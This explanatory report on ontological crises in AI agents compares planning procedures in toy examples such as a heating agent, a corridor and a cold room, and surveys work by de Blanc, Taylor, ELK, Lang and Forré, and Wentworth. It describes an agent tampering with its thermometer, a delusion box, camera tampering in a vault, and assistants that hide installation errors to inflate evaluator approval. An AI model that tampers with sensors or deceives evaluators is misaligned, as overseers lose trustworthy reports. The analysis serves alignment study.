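# Keeping an agent's goals in one world model and its predictions in another

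## What does it mean to keep goals and predictions in separate world models?

In decision theory, an agent is a person or machine that chooses actions to reach a goal. It predicts the results of its actions using a world model, which is an internal description of what exists, how it changes and what the agent will observe. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, which assigns each possible state or history of the world a number for how much the agent wants it. The standard design has one world model and one utility function defined over that model's states. A less common design has two world models. The agent predicts with the newer one, but its goal stays defined in terms of the older one, even after it stops believing the older one. Most writing about this design consists of theory, thought experiments and forum arguments, with little measurement.

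Researchers use "world model" to mean different things. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and found that computer vision researchers often use the term for a video generator, while roboticists use it for learned rules of motion. This report uses the survey's core definition, in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the agent is the part that picks actions for some objective. A model's ontology is the set of things and states it can represent. For example, a street map and a satellite photograph can both help a driver get home, but only the map's ontology includes street names.

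### A heating agent learns some physics

An agent built to keep a living room warm might have a model that contains rooms, windows, a radiator and warmth, a property that every room has to some degree and that leaks out through open windows. Its utility function is 1 for any state in which the living room's warmth is between 20 and 22, and 0 for any other state. A programmer can write this function by hand because she can look at the states and see what they mean. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) treats states that a programmer can understand as a requirement for hand-written goals, and notes that an ontology the agent has learned for itself may not be understandable in this way.

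Then the agent learns that air consists of molecules. Its new model tracks their positions and speeds, and predicts more accurately than the old one how fast the room will cool. But the new model's states don't include warmth, and the utility function is defined in terms of warmth. De Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" for this situation, in which the agent's goals are not well defined in the world model it now believes. In his notation, the old model is O0, the new one is O1, and the utility function is U: O0 → ℝ. U maps states of the old model to real numbers, so it assigns no number to any state of O1.

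De Blanc's own example involves a more fundamental level of physics. His agent knows classical physics and keeps a region of space at a set temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects. So a goal defined in terms of particles is no safer than one defined in terms of warmth, and may be less safe. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* criticizes a common view that utility functions take whole physical configurations of the universe as input. Such a goal is defined in the very terms that a revolution in physics would replace.

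The agent's next action depends on its programming, and it may do nothing. In a thought experiment from Wei Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans*, a household robot collects spare change, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces that model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function throws an error because its inputs are no longer coins and carpets, and the robot crashes.

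Learning threatens an agent's goal only when it changes the ontology of the agent's model, and much learning doesn't. The heating agent, for example, can correct its estimate of how leaky the windows are and still have rooms and warmth in its model. Chu and colleagues reserve the top level of their scale for systems that revise their own models when predictions fail, but those revisions may or may not change the ontology.

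### Ways out of the crisis

One way to avoid the problem is to state the goal purely in terms of sensory input, since the agent's sensors stay the same whatever it comes to believe about the world behind them. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds the approach unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal only stands in for those changes. The agent may also manipulate the signal. For example, a heating agent whose goal is "the thermometer reads 21" could meet it by holding a match under the thermometer.

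A second way is rebinding, which means restating the goal in the new model's terms so that the agent no longer needs the old model. The heating agent works out that warmth is the disordered motion of molecules, writes a new utility function over that motion, and discards the model with warmth in it. De Blanc proposes a form of rebinding in which he looks for a map φ from states of O1 back to states of O0 and applies the old utility function to the result. Writers on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, use the term "ontology identification problem" for the engineering task of keeping an agent working on the same external facts while its representation of them changes. The usual test case, as in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

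Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* uses the heat example to argue for rebinding. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake, and science then showed that heat is particles in motion. They could despair because there is no such thing as heat, or they could decide that heat was particles in motion all along and go on caring about it. Arbital recommends the second response as a default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y replaces X in the utility function. Arbital acknowledges that this is a recommendation about values, which no fact of physics settles. An agent that stopped caring about warmth altogether would be just as self-consistent as one that cares about moving particles, so consistency is no reason to prefer either. Rebinding is also harder when an old concept turns out to cover several different things. Someone who had always counted both chili peppers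 and fireplaces as "warm" has to decide which kind of warmth was valuable, or whether both were.

The agent could also give up the old goal and learn a new one. LessWrong's wiki entry on the subject compares this to a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences to suit the new view of the world. Dai doubts the comparison, since a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from a world of people and matter. The wiki entry warns that an artificial agent could become very unfriendly after such a re-evaluation, and that nobody might notice until something went wrong. In a milder version, the agent keeps the evidence the goal came from. If the heating agent has a log of evenings when its owner was comfortable, it can fit a new rule to that log in terms of molecules. Whether this is a new goal or the old one re-bound to the new model depends on whether the agent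 follows the log or the old definition of warmth when the two conflict.

The remaining option, stated most plainly in a forum reply, is not to move the goal at all. In January 2016 Stuart Armstrong, whose note is listed in LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* index, suggested that ontological crises might be the same problem as AI systems misbehaving outside their training environment. A commenter wondered in reply whether designers could permanently anchor an agent to its original ontology. The agent could build any models it liked, but it could assign value only using the concepts it started with. If it grew up inside a simulation and later found out, it would still make decisions as though the simulated world were what mattered. If it learned that its physics was wrong, it would still care about the objects the old physics had identified.

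The commenter made the proposal out of worry that a sufficiently well-informed agent might see only cellular machinery instead of humans, and stop caring about them. The proposal also let the agent move its values into the new ontology, but only once it had a mapping good enough that both ontologies gave the same answers to questions of value. The commenter sketched this in a few sentences, without giving a mechanism or proving that one exists. Another commenter objected that the crisis may not need an anchor, because an agent that keeps labelled examples can use them to find its old concepts again in the new model.

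### Two descriptions, one utility function

An agent of the kind the commenter described has two models of the world, and its utility function, U, is defined on only one of them. That model, O0, is older and stays fixed. The agent forecasts with a newer model, O1, which is still learning. Some link must connect the two, because a forecast in terms that U does not cover could never affect what the agent does. The link may be a translation map φ, which picks out the states of O0 that correspond to a given state of O1, or something cruder. For the heating agent, O1 forecasts what the molecules will do if the radiator comes on, the link turns that forecast into a statement about warmth, and U scores the statement.

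Keeping goals and predictions in separate world models requires more than putting them in separate parts of the program. Ordinary agents already do that, and it is good practice, because an agent whose preferences bias its forecasts will plan badly. But an ordinary agent's utility function still takes its input from the states of the model that makes the forecasts. If a model with a new ontology replaces that one, the utility function no longer works, however cleanly the programmer separated the code.

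An agent can have several models without keeping its goals and predictions separate. De Blanc imagines that in practice an agent would spread its belief over many ontologies, with its utility function translated into all of them before anyone turns the agent on. Such an agent treats each ontology as possibly true, whereas a two-model agent can be certain that O0 is false and still use it to judge what is worth having.

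Keeping two models is hardest to distinguish from rebinding. Given a map φ, the agent can compute U(φ(s)) for any state s of O1, which is already a utility function on O1. An agent that keeps O0 and one that discards it will therefore make identical choices at first, but they differ at the next upgrade. If the heating agent moves from molecules to quantum fields, the rebinding agent has to find what corresponds to molecular motion, because that is now its goal, while the two-model agent still looks for what corresponds to a warm room. Errors can accumulate over the rebinding agent's successive translations. The two-model agent avoids this by translating from the original each time, but it has to map between models that differ more. These differences follow from the definitions alone and don't settle which agent ends up closer to what its designers meant.

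In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a different idea with a similar name. He suggested that goals are better understood as models than as utility functions. A goal-model is the same type of object as a world model, but it represents the world as the agent wants it to be. He took the idea from predictive processing, a theory of the mind in which beliefs and goals are both generative models, with beliefs mainly predicting observations and goals mainly "predicting" actions. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow", because they score practically any world on fairly simple features, and goal-models as "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a rich sense of how every part of a cathedral should fit together but no meaningful score for how far some other cathedral falls short. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he does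 not know what a world model is either.

A goal-model for the heating agent would show the living room at 21 degrees, whereas the goal-bearing model O0 also contains freezing living rooms and an account of how they warm up. O0 depicts the world as the agent once believed it to be, and the agent's preferences come from the scores that U attaches. Goal-models also face the crisis. Ngo likes them partly because they allow talk of the distance between a belief and a goal, but if the beliefs are about molecules and the goal is about warmth, measuring that distance requires a translation too. One reader argues in a comment on *On Goal-Models* that they would at least help with repairs, since a goal that includes some account of how its parts relate gives the agent something to work from when one part turns out not to exist. This is the reader's opinion, and the comment doesn't include a worked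 example.

### Separation by design and by default

An agent can come to have two models in two ways. Designers can build the separation in, as the 2016 commenter had in mind. They choose O0, know what it contains, and forbid the agent to assign value in any other terms. The separation can also arise without anyone choosing it, if the agent acquires goals while its model of the world is crude, later learns a better model, and keeps its goals in the old one.

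*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a partial example of the designed kind. It distinguishes a "learning world", where the agent interacts with its environment and improves its predictions, from a "planning world" that the agent's computer constructs. The planning world combines a learned prediction function with a reward function and starts from the current state of the environment. The agent works out the best policy in the planning world and carries it out in the real one. The goal is therefore in a separate model that the designers specify. In the basic version, however, the agent can build a new planning world at every time step using what it has learned so far, so the model containing the goal is updated along with the agent's predictions. In a strict two-model agent, the goal's model would not be updated this way.

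Humans are the best candidate for an agent that has this separation without anyone having designed it. People have long known that everything around them consists of particles, but Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* suggests that they have never adjusted their values to match. They still think of the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic items, and they attribute pain to a person without specifying which arrangement of particles it is. As far as Dai can tell, they use the new physics only in limited circumstances, to improve a prediction, and otherwise keep their old ontology and values. He thinks this is rather clever because it spares them from defining pain or the self in physical terms. But he doubts that it would work in a future where people run as many copies on strange hardware or merge into group minds.

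Arbital gives much the same description of human psychology: emotions attach automatically to the mind's built-in picture of the world and not to learned, abstract ones. Since people cannot rewrite their own emotions, it advises them to make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of fast-moving particles. The feeling still belongs to the built-in picture, so it has not really been rebound, and the habit serves as a translation map from the learned picture to the built-in one. Both accounts rest on reflection rather than experiment, though what they describe is easy enough to recognise.

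The two kinds of separation need separate evidence. If humans manage with an unplanned split, that shows such a split can occur and last a long time in a creature that can't edit its own mind. This is only weak evidence about an agent that can edit itself and has a rule against moving its goals.

Three questions remain for either kind. Does the separation last, or would a capable agent eventually merge its two models? Do the models drift apart as the predictive one keeps learning, until the link between them no longer carries the goal from one to the other? And does the arrangement make an agent safer or more dangerous? People disagreed about this last question early on. The 2016 commenter wanted the anchor to protect humans, while LessWrong's wiki entry places the continued use of old goals after a crisis at the worst end of its list, as a possible threat to human existence.

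## How can an agent with two world models choose an action?

An agent with one world model can choose the action with the highest expected utility. For each action, it uses the model to work out the probability of each outcome, multiplies each probability by the outcome's utility, and adds up the results. An agent with two world models gets its best probabilities from O1 but has utilities only for the states of O0, so it can't multiply them without a way to connect the two models. It could avoid this problem by ignoring O1 and planning in O0 alone. Otherwise, it could use a translation map, φ, to turn O1's forecasts into states of O0, or it could take only the sensor readings that O1 forecasts and work out in O0 what they mean.

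The AI researcher Jessica Taylor described both planning in the goal-bearing model and planning through a translation map in *A sketch of a value learning sovereign*. She was working on a slightly different problem, in which an AI serves a human whose ontology differs from its own, so the human's model corresponds to O0 and the AI's to O1. She defines an ontology as a set of world states, a starting distribution over them, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what the agent observes in each state. In her example, a vacuum cleaner moves along a row of ten squares. The state records its position and which squares are clean, but the machine observes only the square it is on. Taylor offers her concrete models as illustrations and expects them to be wrong in detail. Her definitions also apply to a single agent with an old model and a new one.

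### Planning in the old model alone

The simplest procedure leaves O1 out. The agent simulates each action in O0, scores the resulting states, and picks the action with the best score:

score(a) = Σ P0(s0 | a) · U(s0)

Here a is an action, s0 is a state of O0, and P0(s0 | a) is the probability that O0 assigns to that state if the agent takes the action. The sum runs over all the states of O0. The agent doesn't need to translate anything, because the forecast and the utility function are both defined over these states.

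Taylor points out that an AI that plans this way can still be useful to a human, because it may search better than the human does. Her example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a long logical formula true. A person may be unable to find such values but still quickly see that a proposed set works. However, the procedure doesn't benefit from the AI's better predictions. A commenter replied that the procedure will work well only if the human can develop as good a world model as the AI can.

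That condition is hard for a two-model agent to meet, because its O0 is out of date by definition. Even if the agent has spent years improving O1, none of that learning affects what it does. It also can't learn from its failures, because O0 is fixed. If O0 contains a false rule that drawing the curtains heats a room, the agent will draw the curtains every cold evening and keep expecting it to work.

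### Translating the new model's forecast

In the translation procedure, the agent simulates each action in O1, uses φ to find the corresponding states of O0, and applies the utility function to those:

score(a) = Σ P1(s1 | a) · Σ φ(s0 | s1) · U(s0)

The outer sum runs over the states of O1 and the inner sum over the states of O0. The map gives probabilities because a state of O1 may not match any single state of O0. If the air is hot near the ceiling and cold near the floor, φ might assign probability 0.6 to a warm room and 0.4 to a cold one. If a warm room is worth 1 and a cold one 0, this state is worth 0.6.

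Taylor writes the same idea as U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))], where ω is a whole history of the world in the AI's ontology and U_H is the human's utility function. She thinks mapping single states is probably more intuitive than mapping histories, but that the choice matters little.

This procedure uses everything that O1 has learned, but it depends on a good φ, and Taylor is pessimistic about getting one. A map that can pick out diamonds in a new ontology might still fail on an abstract concept such as a person's autonomy. An agent that optimises strongly will also tend to find whatever outcomes φ wrongly classes as good.

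### Letting the old model interpret the sensors

Both of the agent's models describe the same thermometer, even if one of them contains warmth and the other contains molecules. This suggests a procedure that needs no map between their hidden states. O1 forecasts what the sensors will read after each action, and the agent then uses O0 to infer what state of the world such a reading would indicate:

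score(a) = Σ P1(o | a) · Σ P0(s0 | o) · U(s0)

Here o is a sensor reading, and P0(s0 | o) is the probability of state s0 given that reading, according to O0. In the comments under her post, Taylor leans towards a similar approach. The most promising option she could see was to plan in the human's ontology, with an adjustment for the AI's different predictions but not for its internal representation. She did not work out the adjustment, and passing on the predicted sensor readings is only one candidate.

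In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a planner that works this way and explain why it worries them. In their thought experiment, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce an equally good video.

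### A cold room with three actions

The three procedures can recommend three different actions in the same situation. The example below and its numbers were invented for this report. An agent is in a cold room, and its utility is 1 if the room becomes warm and 0 otherwise. It can turn on the heater, burn the furniture, or hold a match to the thermometer. O0 dates from before the agent learned about combustion, so in O0 only the heater can warm a room. In O0, the thermometer is also always right, and the agent judges the room in O0 only by the thermometer, ignoring what it has just done. The map φ classifies a room as warm or cold by the state of its air.

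| Procedure | What its score measures | Heater | Burn the furniture | Match to the thermometer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in O0 | Probability in O0 that the room warms | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Heater |
| Translate through φ | Probability in O1 that the room warms | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 | Fire |
| Interpret the sensors | Probability in O1 that the thermometer reads warm | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Match |

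The agent that plans in O0 turns on the heater because O0 has no rule connecting flames with warmth. This would please its owner, but only by luck, because the agent doesn't care about the furniture. If O0 had such a rule, the agent would have burned the chairs too.

The agent that translates burns the furniture because O1 correctly predicts that a fire is more likely than the heater to warm the room. This is the right choice given the agent's utility function. The problem for the owner is that the utility function leaves out furniture, and improving φ would not fix that.

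The agent that interprets its sensors holds up the match. O1 contains the fact that the room will stay cold, and the agent had to understand heat and thermometers well to predict the reading. But only the reading passes from O1 to O0, so the cold room doesn't affect the score.

The agent might do better if it also conditioned O0 on the action it had taken. Suppose that O0 gives the room a 0.01 chance of warming with the heater off, and gives the thermometer a 0.001 chance of reading warm in a cold room and no chance of reading cold in a warm one. If the agent uses the match and the thermometer reads warm, the probability of a warm room is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.91, by Bayes' rule. The agent still chooses the match, because the heater and the fire each score slightly less, about 0.90. If the chance of a false warm reading is 0.01 instead, the match scores only about 0.50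 and the agent turns on the heater. So conditioning on the action helps only if O0 also assigns a high enough probability to a false warm reading.

### What goes wrong when only readings cross over

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same structure with a person in the place of O0. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The human evaluator sees only some observations and gives feedback based on what they believe happened. The true value of a policy, J, is the average value of what actually happens under it. Its apparent value, J_obs, is the average value that the evaluator would infer from the observations. Standard training in this setting favours policies with a high J_obs.

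They prove that when each state of the world leads to exactly one observation, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show at least one of two faults compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs. The first is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more. The second is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less. The match is a case of deceptive inflation, with an apparent value of 1 and a true value of 0. The paper's example of overjustification is an assistant that prints a long installation log the user would rather not see, because a silent success might look like a skipped task.

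The faults depend on how suspicious the evaluator is, as they did in the cold room. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant can hide the error messages from a failed software installation. If the evaluator thinks a missing message is unlikely to mean a hidden failure, training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues calculated the level of suspicion at which this should stop, and their simulations of very small artificial problems matched the calculation. The paper also notes that an evaluator who reasoned ideally and knew both the AI's policy and the true workings of the environment would not be fooled, so J_obs would equal J. The agent can't rely on O0 to be such an evaluator, because it replaced O0 for getting the workings of the world wrong.

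Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate true value from apparent value more cleanly. They describe a course of events by its features, and a person's values by a weight for each feature. The true value is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The apparent value uses the same weights, but multiplies each by how strongly the person believes its feature is present. In the cold room, the feature "warm room" has a weight of 1 under both the translation and the sensor procedure. After the match, its actual strength is 0 and its believed strength is 1.

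Lang and Forré also describe a real case from 2017, in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré suggest modelling what the evaluators believed. If a person approves of a video because they think it shows a grasp, their approval is evidence that they want grasping.

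A designer who trains the link between the models from examples may not be able to tell which procedure the agent has learned. Christiano and colleagues compare two programs that could answer questions about the vault. A "direct translator" works from the AI's own picture of events. If that picture records what is at every point in space, the translator can find the diamond's coordinates and report whether they lie inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes this as translating the observations correctly and then filling in everything else by inference in the human's model. If the training examples include only events that people judged correctly, both programs give the same answers throughout training. Likewise, a hundred evenings with a working heater and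 an accurate thermometer would not show whether an agent had learned to translate O1's states or to interpret its sensors.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discussed this failure before these papers did. It describes a "delusion box," proposed by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, that lets an agent alter its own observations before they reach it. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, and an agent whose reward arrives as part of its observations expects an average reward r below 1 without the box. If p is the agent's probability that the box exists, then using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most rp + (1 − p). Exploration can raise p close to 1, and using the box is then worth more. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's argument is not a complete proof.

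Hibbard proposes that an agent should first infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then compute utility from the states of that model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and he would avoid anything that stopped him from having an accurate picture of them. His evidence that such an agent would leave the delusion box alone comes from two simple examples, and he says he hasn't proved it for any broad class of agents. In his design, the programmer describes in advance the things that matter, perhaps in words or pictures, and the agent looks for structures in its learned model that match the descriptions. If it finds none, it fails or keeps looking.

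### De Blanc's method for finding φ

Hibbard does not specify how the matching should work. De Blanc gives a procedure for finding φ, but only for small models of a kind he calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, it takes in the agent's action, moves to a new hidden state, and produces a sensor reading. The new state depends, with some randomness, on the action and the previous state, while the reading depends only on the current state. De Blanc assumes that O0 and O1 have the same possible actions and readings because the agent's body fixes both.

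A few tables of probabilities describe the whole model. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, where x is a label, not an exponent. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the possible next states from one current state. One output matrix, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model's matrices are T0ˣ and A0, and the new model's are T1ˣ and A1. The map φ is also a matrix, and each of its columns gives the probabilities that one state of O1 corresponds to each state of O0.

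De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models differ only in the names of their states, φ should match the states exactly, and if the models are nearly identical, φ should come close to an exact match. He expects near-matches because both models describe the same reality. A perfect match would work in both directions, so he searches at the same time for a second map, from O0 to O1, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse.

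The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. To predict the result of action x in O1, the agent could translate its present O1 state into O0 with φ, apply the action there with T0ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to O1's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T0ˣφ (applied from right to left) should be close to T1ˣ. Similarly, φT1ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T0ˣ. Translating a state should also leave its sensor readings nearly unchanged, so A0φ should be close to A1, and A1φ⁻¹ should be close to A0.

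To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution, q, approximates another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are the same and grows as q gives less probability to things that are likely under p. If a coin is certain to land heads and someone models it as fair, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the coin is fair and someone models it as certain to land heads, the divergence is infinite, because the model rules out something that happens half the time. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns. He treats the original T and A matrices as the true distributions and the translated ones as approximations. The best pair of maps minimises this total:

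Σ D(T1ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T0ˣφ) + D(A1 ‖ A0φ) + Σ D(T0ˣ ‖ φT1ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1φ⁻¹)

Both sums run over all actions x. The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in each output term, which makes the dimensions incompatible, so the terms here follow the paper's description in words.

This total does not include the utility function. De Blanc's method searches for the map that best preserves predictions, and it gives no extra weight to distinctions that matter to the goal.

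### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tested the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should still go to the right end. A weaker case could be made for the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be strange.

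His program started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more, a technique called hill climbing. It got stuck in several different places, and he reports the best result from ten runs. The map φ came out as follows, with each column showing how one square of the new corridor corresponds to the squares of the old one:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
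|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old square 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old square 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old square 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the old four-square corridor correspond to the ends of the new five-square one, and the new middle square is about half old square 2 and half old square 3. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Translating them through φ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor.

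The output terms explain why the ends match so firmly. In the new corridor, an agent on square 5 always sees the right end. In the old corridor, an agent sees the right end only from square 4. If φ matched new square 5 less than fully to old square 4, the term D(A1 ‖ A0φ) would rise. The three middle squares look alike to the agent, so their matches in φ depend on how the squares connect.

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds at the ends but less so in the middle of the longer corridor, where, by his figures, new square 3 has only a 0.276 chance of coming back as itself. Some loss is unavoidable when five squares have to fit into four, and it does no harm here because the agent doesn't care about the middle. If its goal had been old square 2, new square 2 would have been worth 1 and new square 3 about 0.5.

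The corridor has reliable sensors, and the cold room shows what the method could do without them. Suppose that in O1 the room is cold and a match is warming the thermometer, so the thermometer is certain to read warm. In O0 a warm reading occurs only in a warm room. If φ classed this state as a cold room, a reading that is certain in O1 would have zero probability in O0, and the divergence would be infinite. De Blanc's criterion would therefore force φ to class the state as at least partly warm, and translation would then bring back some of the reward for holding up the match. Giving the thermometer in O0 a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading would reduce the divergence from classing the room as cold to about 6.9, but classing it as warm would still add almost nothing to that term. This follows from de Blanc's formula, though he does not report it. It suggests that φ should not have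 to reproduce the old model's mistakes about its own sensors.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and acknowledges that it covers only finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves others to handle new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and larger models with internal structure. He also questions his starting point of separating uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. An alternative would be a single model in which only some states have utilities and the agent generalises to the rest.

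Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, had further doubts. One asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of its two inputs, and whether an agent that used it might behave erratically as it changed ontologies. Another thought the search for an algorithm was premature at best, since choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The corridor example doesn't answer either objection, because it shows only that the method found the right answer in one case where that answer was obvious.

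### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's method always returns the best map it can find, even if that map is poor. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one model's concepts are guaranteed to be recoverable from another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable has to account for everything the two observables have in common, so once the agent knows the variable's value, seeing one observable doesn't help it predict the other.

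They prove that Alice can be sure Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he has chosen, if and only if hers meets a further condition, that its value can be worked out from either observable alone. The condition is necessary because Bob could use one of the observables as his hidden variable, and that observable would then have to determine Alice's variable. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. A version of the theorem holds when the conditions are only approximately true, with the error measured by the same divergence that de Blanc uses.

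The theorem's standard example, a gas that has settled to an even temperature, suits the heating agent well. The temperature can be worked out from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one portion give no further information about the other. So an agent that switches from a model of warmth to a model of molecules should be able to find warmth in the new model. But the theorem covers only observables about which both models make the same predictions, and O0 and O1 disagree about what happens after a furniture fire. A room with hot air at the ceiling and cold air at the floor doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem also proves only that a translation exists, and doesn't give a practical way to compute it in a large model.

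Lang and Forré define a linear ontology translation, which expresses each feature of one ontology as a weighted sum of the features of another. As a direction for future experiments, they tentatively suggest looking for the human's features in the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. Interpretability researchers already use similar linear maps to extract human-understandable concepts from language models.

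### Scoring through φ is already a translated goal

If the agent finds a φ that its designers like, U and φ together amount to a utility function on O1, even though the agent seems to have its goal in one model and its predictions in another. This is why an agent that keeps O0 and one that rebinds its goal start out making the same choices.

Both agents give every action the same score. The old utilities can be written as a row of numbers u, and O1's forecast for an action as a column of probabilities p. The agent that keeps its models apart translates the forecast with φ and then scores it, which gives u(φp), while the agent that has rebound its goal translates the utilities first and then applies them to the forecast, which gives (uφ)p. These are equal because matrix multiplication is associative. In the corridor, an agent could store the row 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and delete the four-square model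 and φ without changing how it acts, as long as its model of the corridor stayed the same.

The sensor procedure also contains a translation. If the agent judges each reading in O0 regardless of its action, then every reading has a fixed value, and the procedure gives the agent a goal about readings. A1 gives the probability of each reading in each state of O1, so every state of O1 has a value as well. The agent with the match therefore behaves exactly like an agent that has restated "a warm room" as "a warm thermometer". Nobody chose this translation, which results from passing only the readings between the two models.

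Keeping the goal in O0 can therefore differ from rebinding in only a few ways. For example, the agent may have no φ and plan in O0 alone. It then behaves differently from an agent that rebinds its goal, but it ignores what it has learned.

Alternatively, the agent may be able to revise φ. De Blanc's program found several maps that it could not improve by small steps, and some were worse than others. An agent that had adopted a bad map could search again and replace it if it had kept O0, but if it had kept only the translated utilities, it would have nothing to check them against. The same applies when O1 changes. Hibbard's design may or may not allow such revision, depending on whether the agent keeps the programmer's original descriptions and matches them again each time its model changes.

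The remaining possibility is that φ never changes but people can inspect it. In the corridor, φ shows that the new middle square counts as half of one old square and half of another, while the translated utilities don't. For the heating agent, an engineer could look up how φ classes a cold room with a match under its thermometer, which would be hard to find in a list of values for arrangements of molecules. Being able to inspect φ affects the agent's choices only if someone looks at φ, or at the plans it leads the agent to favour, and has the power to change them.

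## What happens to a goal when the new model has no counterpart for it?

The goal in the corridor example was easy to translate because the longer corridor also had a right end. Often a new model contains nothing that matches the old goal so closely. The damage to the goal depends on what has happened to its terms. What a term refers to may turn out to be several kinds of thing (refinement), to consist of something else (replacement), or never to have existed (elimination).

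### Carbon, ideal gases and the ether

Carbon is an example of refinement. A model from 1900 has one kind of carbon atom. A modern model has three natural kinds, carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14, which all have six protons but differ in number of neutrons. If an agent wants carbon, φ can class all three as carbon, and the agent acts much as before.

As an example of replacement, suppose an agent's O0 contains only ideal gases, whose particles take up no room and don't attract each other, and the agent wants as much gas as possible in a tank. Its new model contains molecules that have a size and attract each other, so it has no ideal gas. At ordinary pressures the two models nearly agree, and φ can match one to the other with little error. But packing in more gas means squeezing and cooling the molecules, which makes them stop behaving like an ideal gas. Eventually they turn into a liquid,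 which O0 doesn't contain. So replacement works only where the old model was a good approximation, and pursuing its goal can take the agent outside that region.

The ether is a case of elimination. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through this medium, which filled all of space. Imagine an agent from that period whose goal is to keep a telescope at rest relative to the ether. Modern physics has no ether, so φ has no basis for classing states as "at rest" or "moving". If it puts every state in the same class, all actions get the same score, and the goal no longer influences what the agent does, even though it is still defined in O0. A designer could pick a stand-in, such as rest relative to the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but nothing in O0 supports that choice.

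*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) also argues that the subject is several problems of different difficulty. The thesis separates changes in a model's level of detail from changes of context, such as a move to a culture where pointing a finger is an insult. It also describes "warrantless goals", such as an order to find the sister of someone who has none. This resembles elimination but is milder, because the new model still contains sisters in general, so the agent can score the outcome as a failure and report it.

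### A diamond maximiser in a universe of classical atoms

The telescope agent had a simple old model that couldn't explain the new evidence. The result is stranger when the old ontology is rich enough to explain almost anything, as in an Arbital example based on AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could be turning its actions into its observations and rewards. Among the programs that have predicted correctly so far, it gives more weight to shorter ones. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward across the weighted programs.

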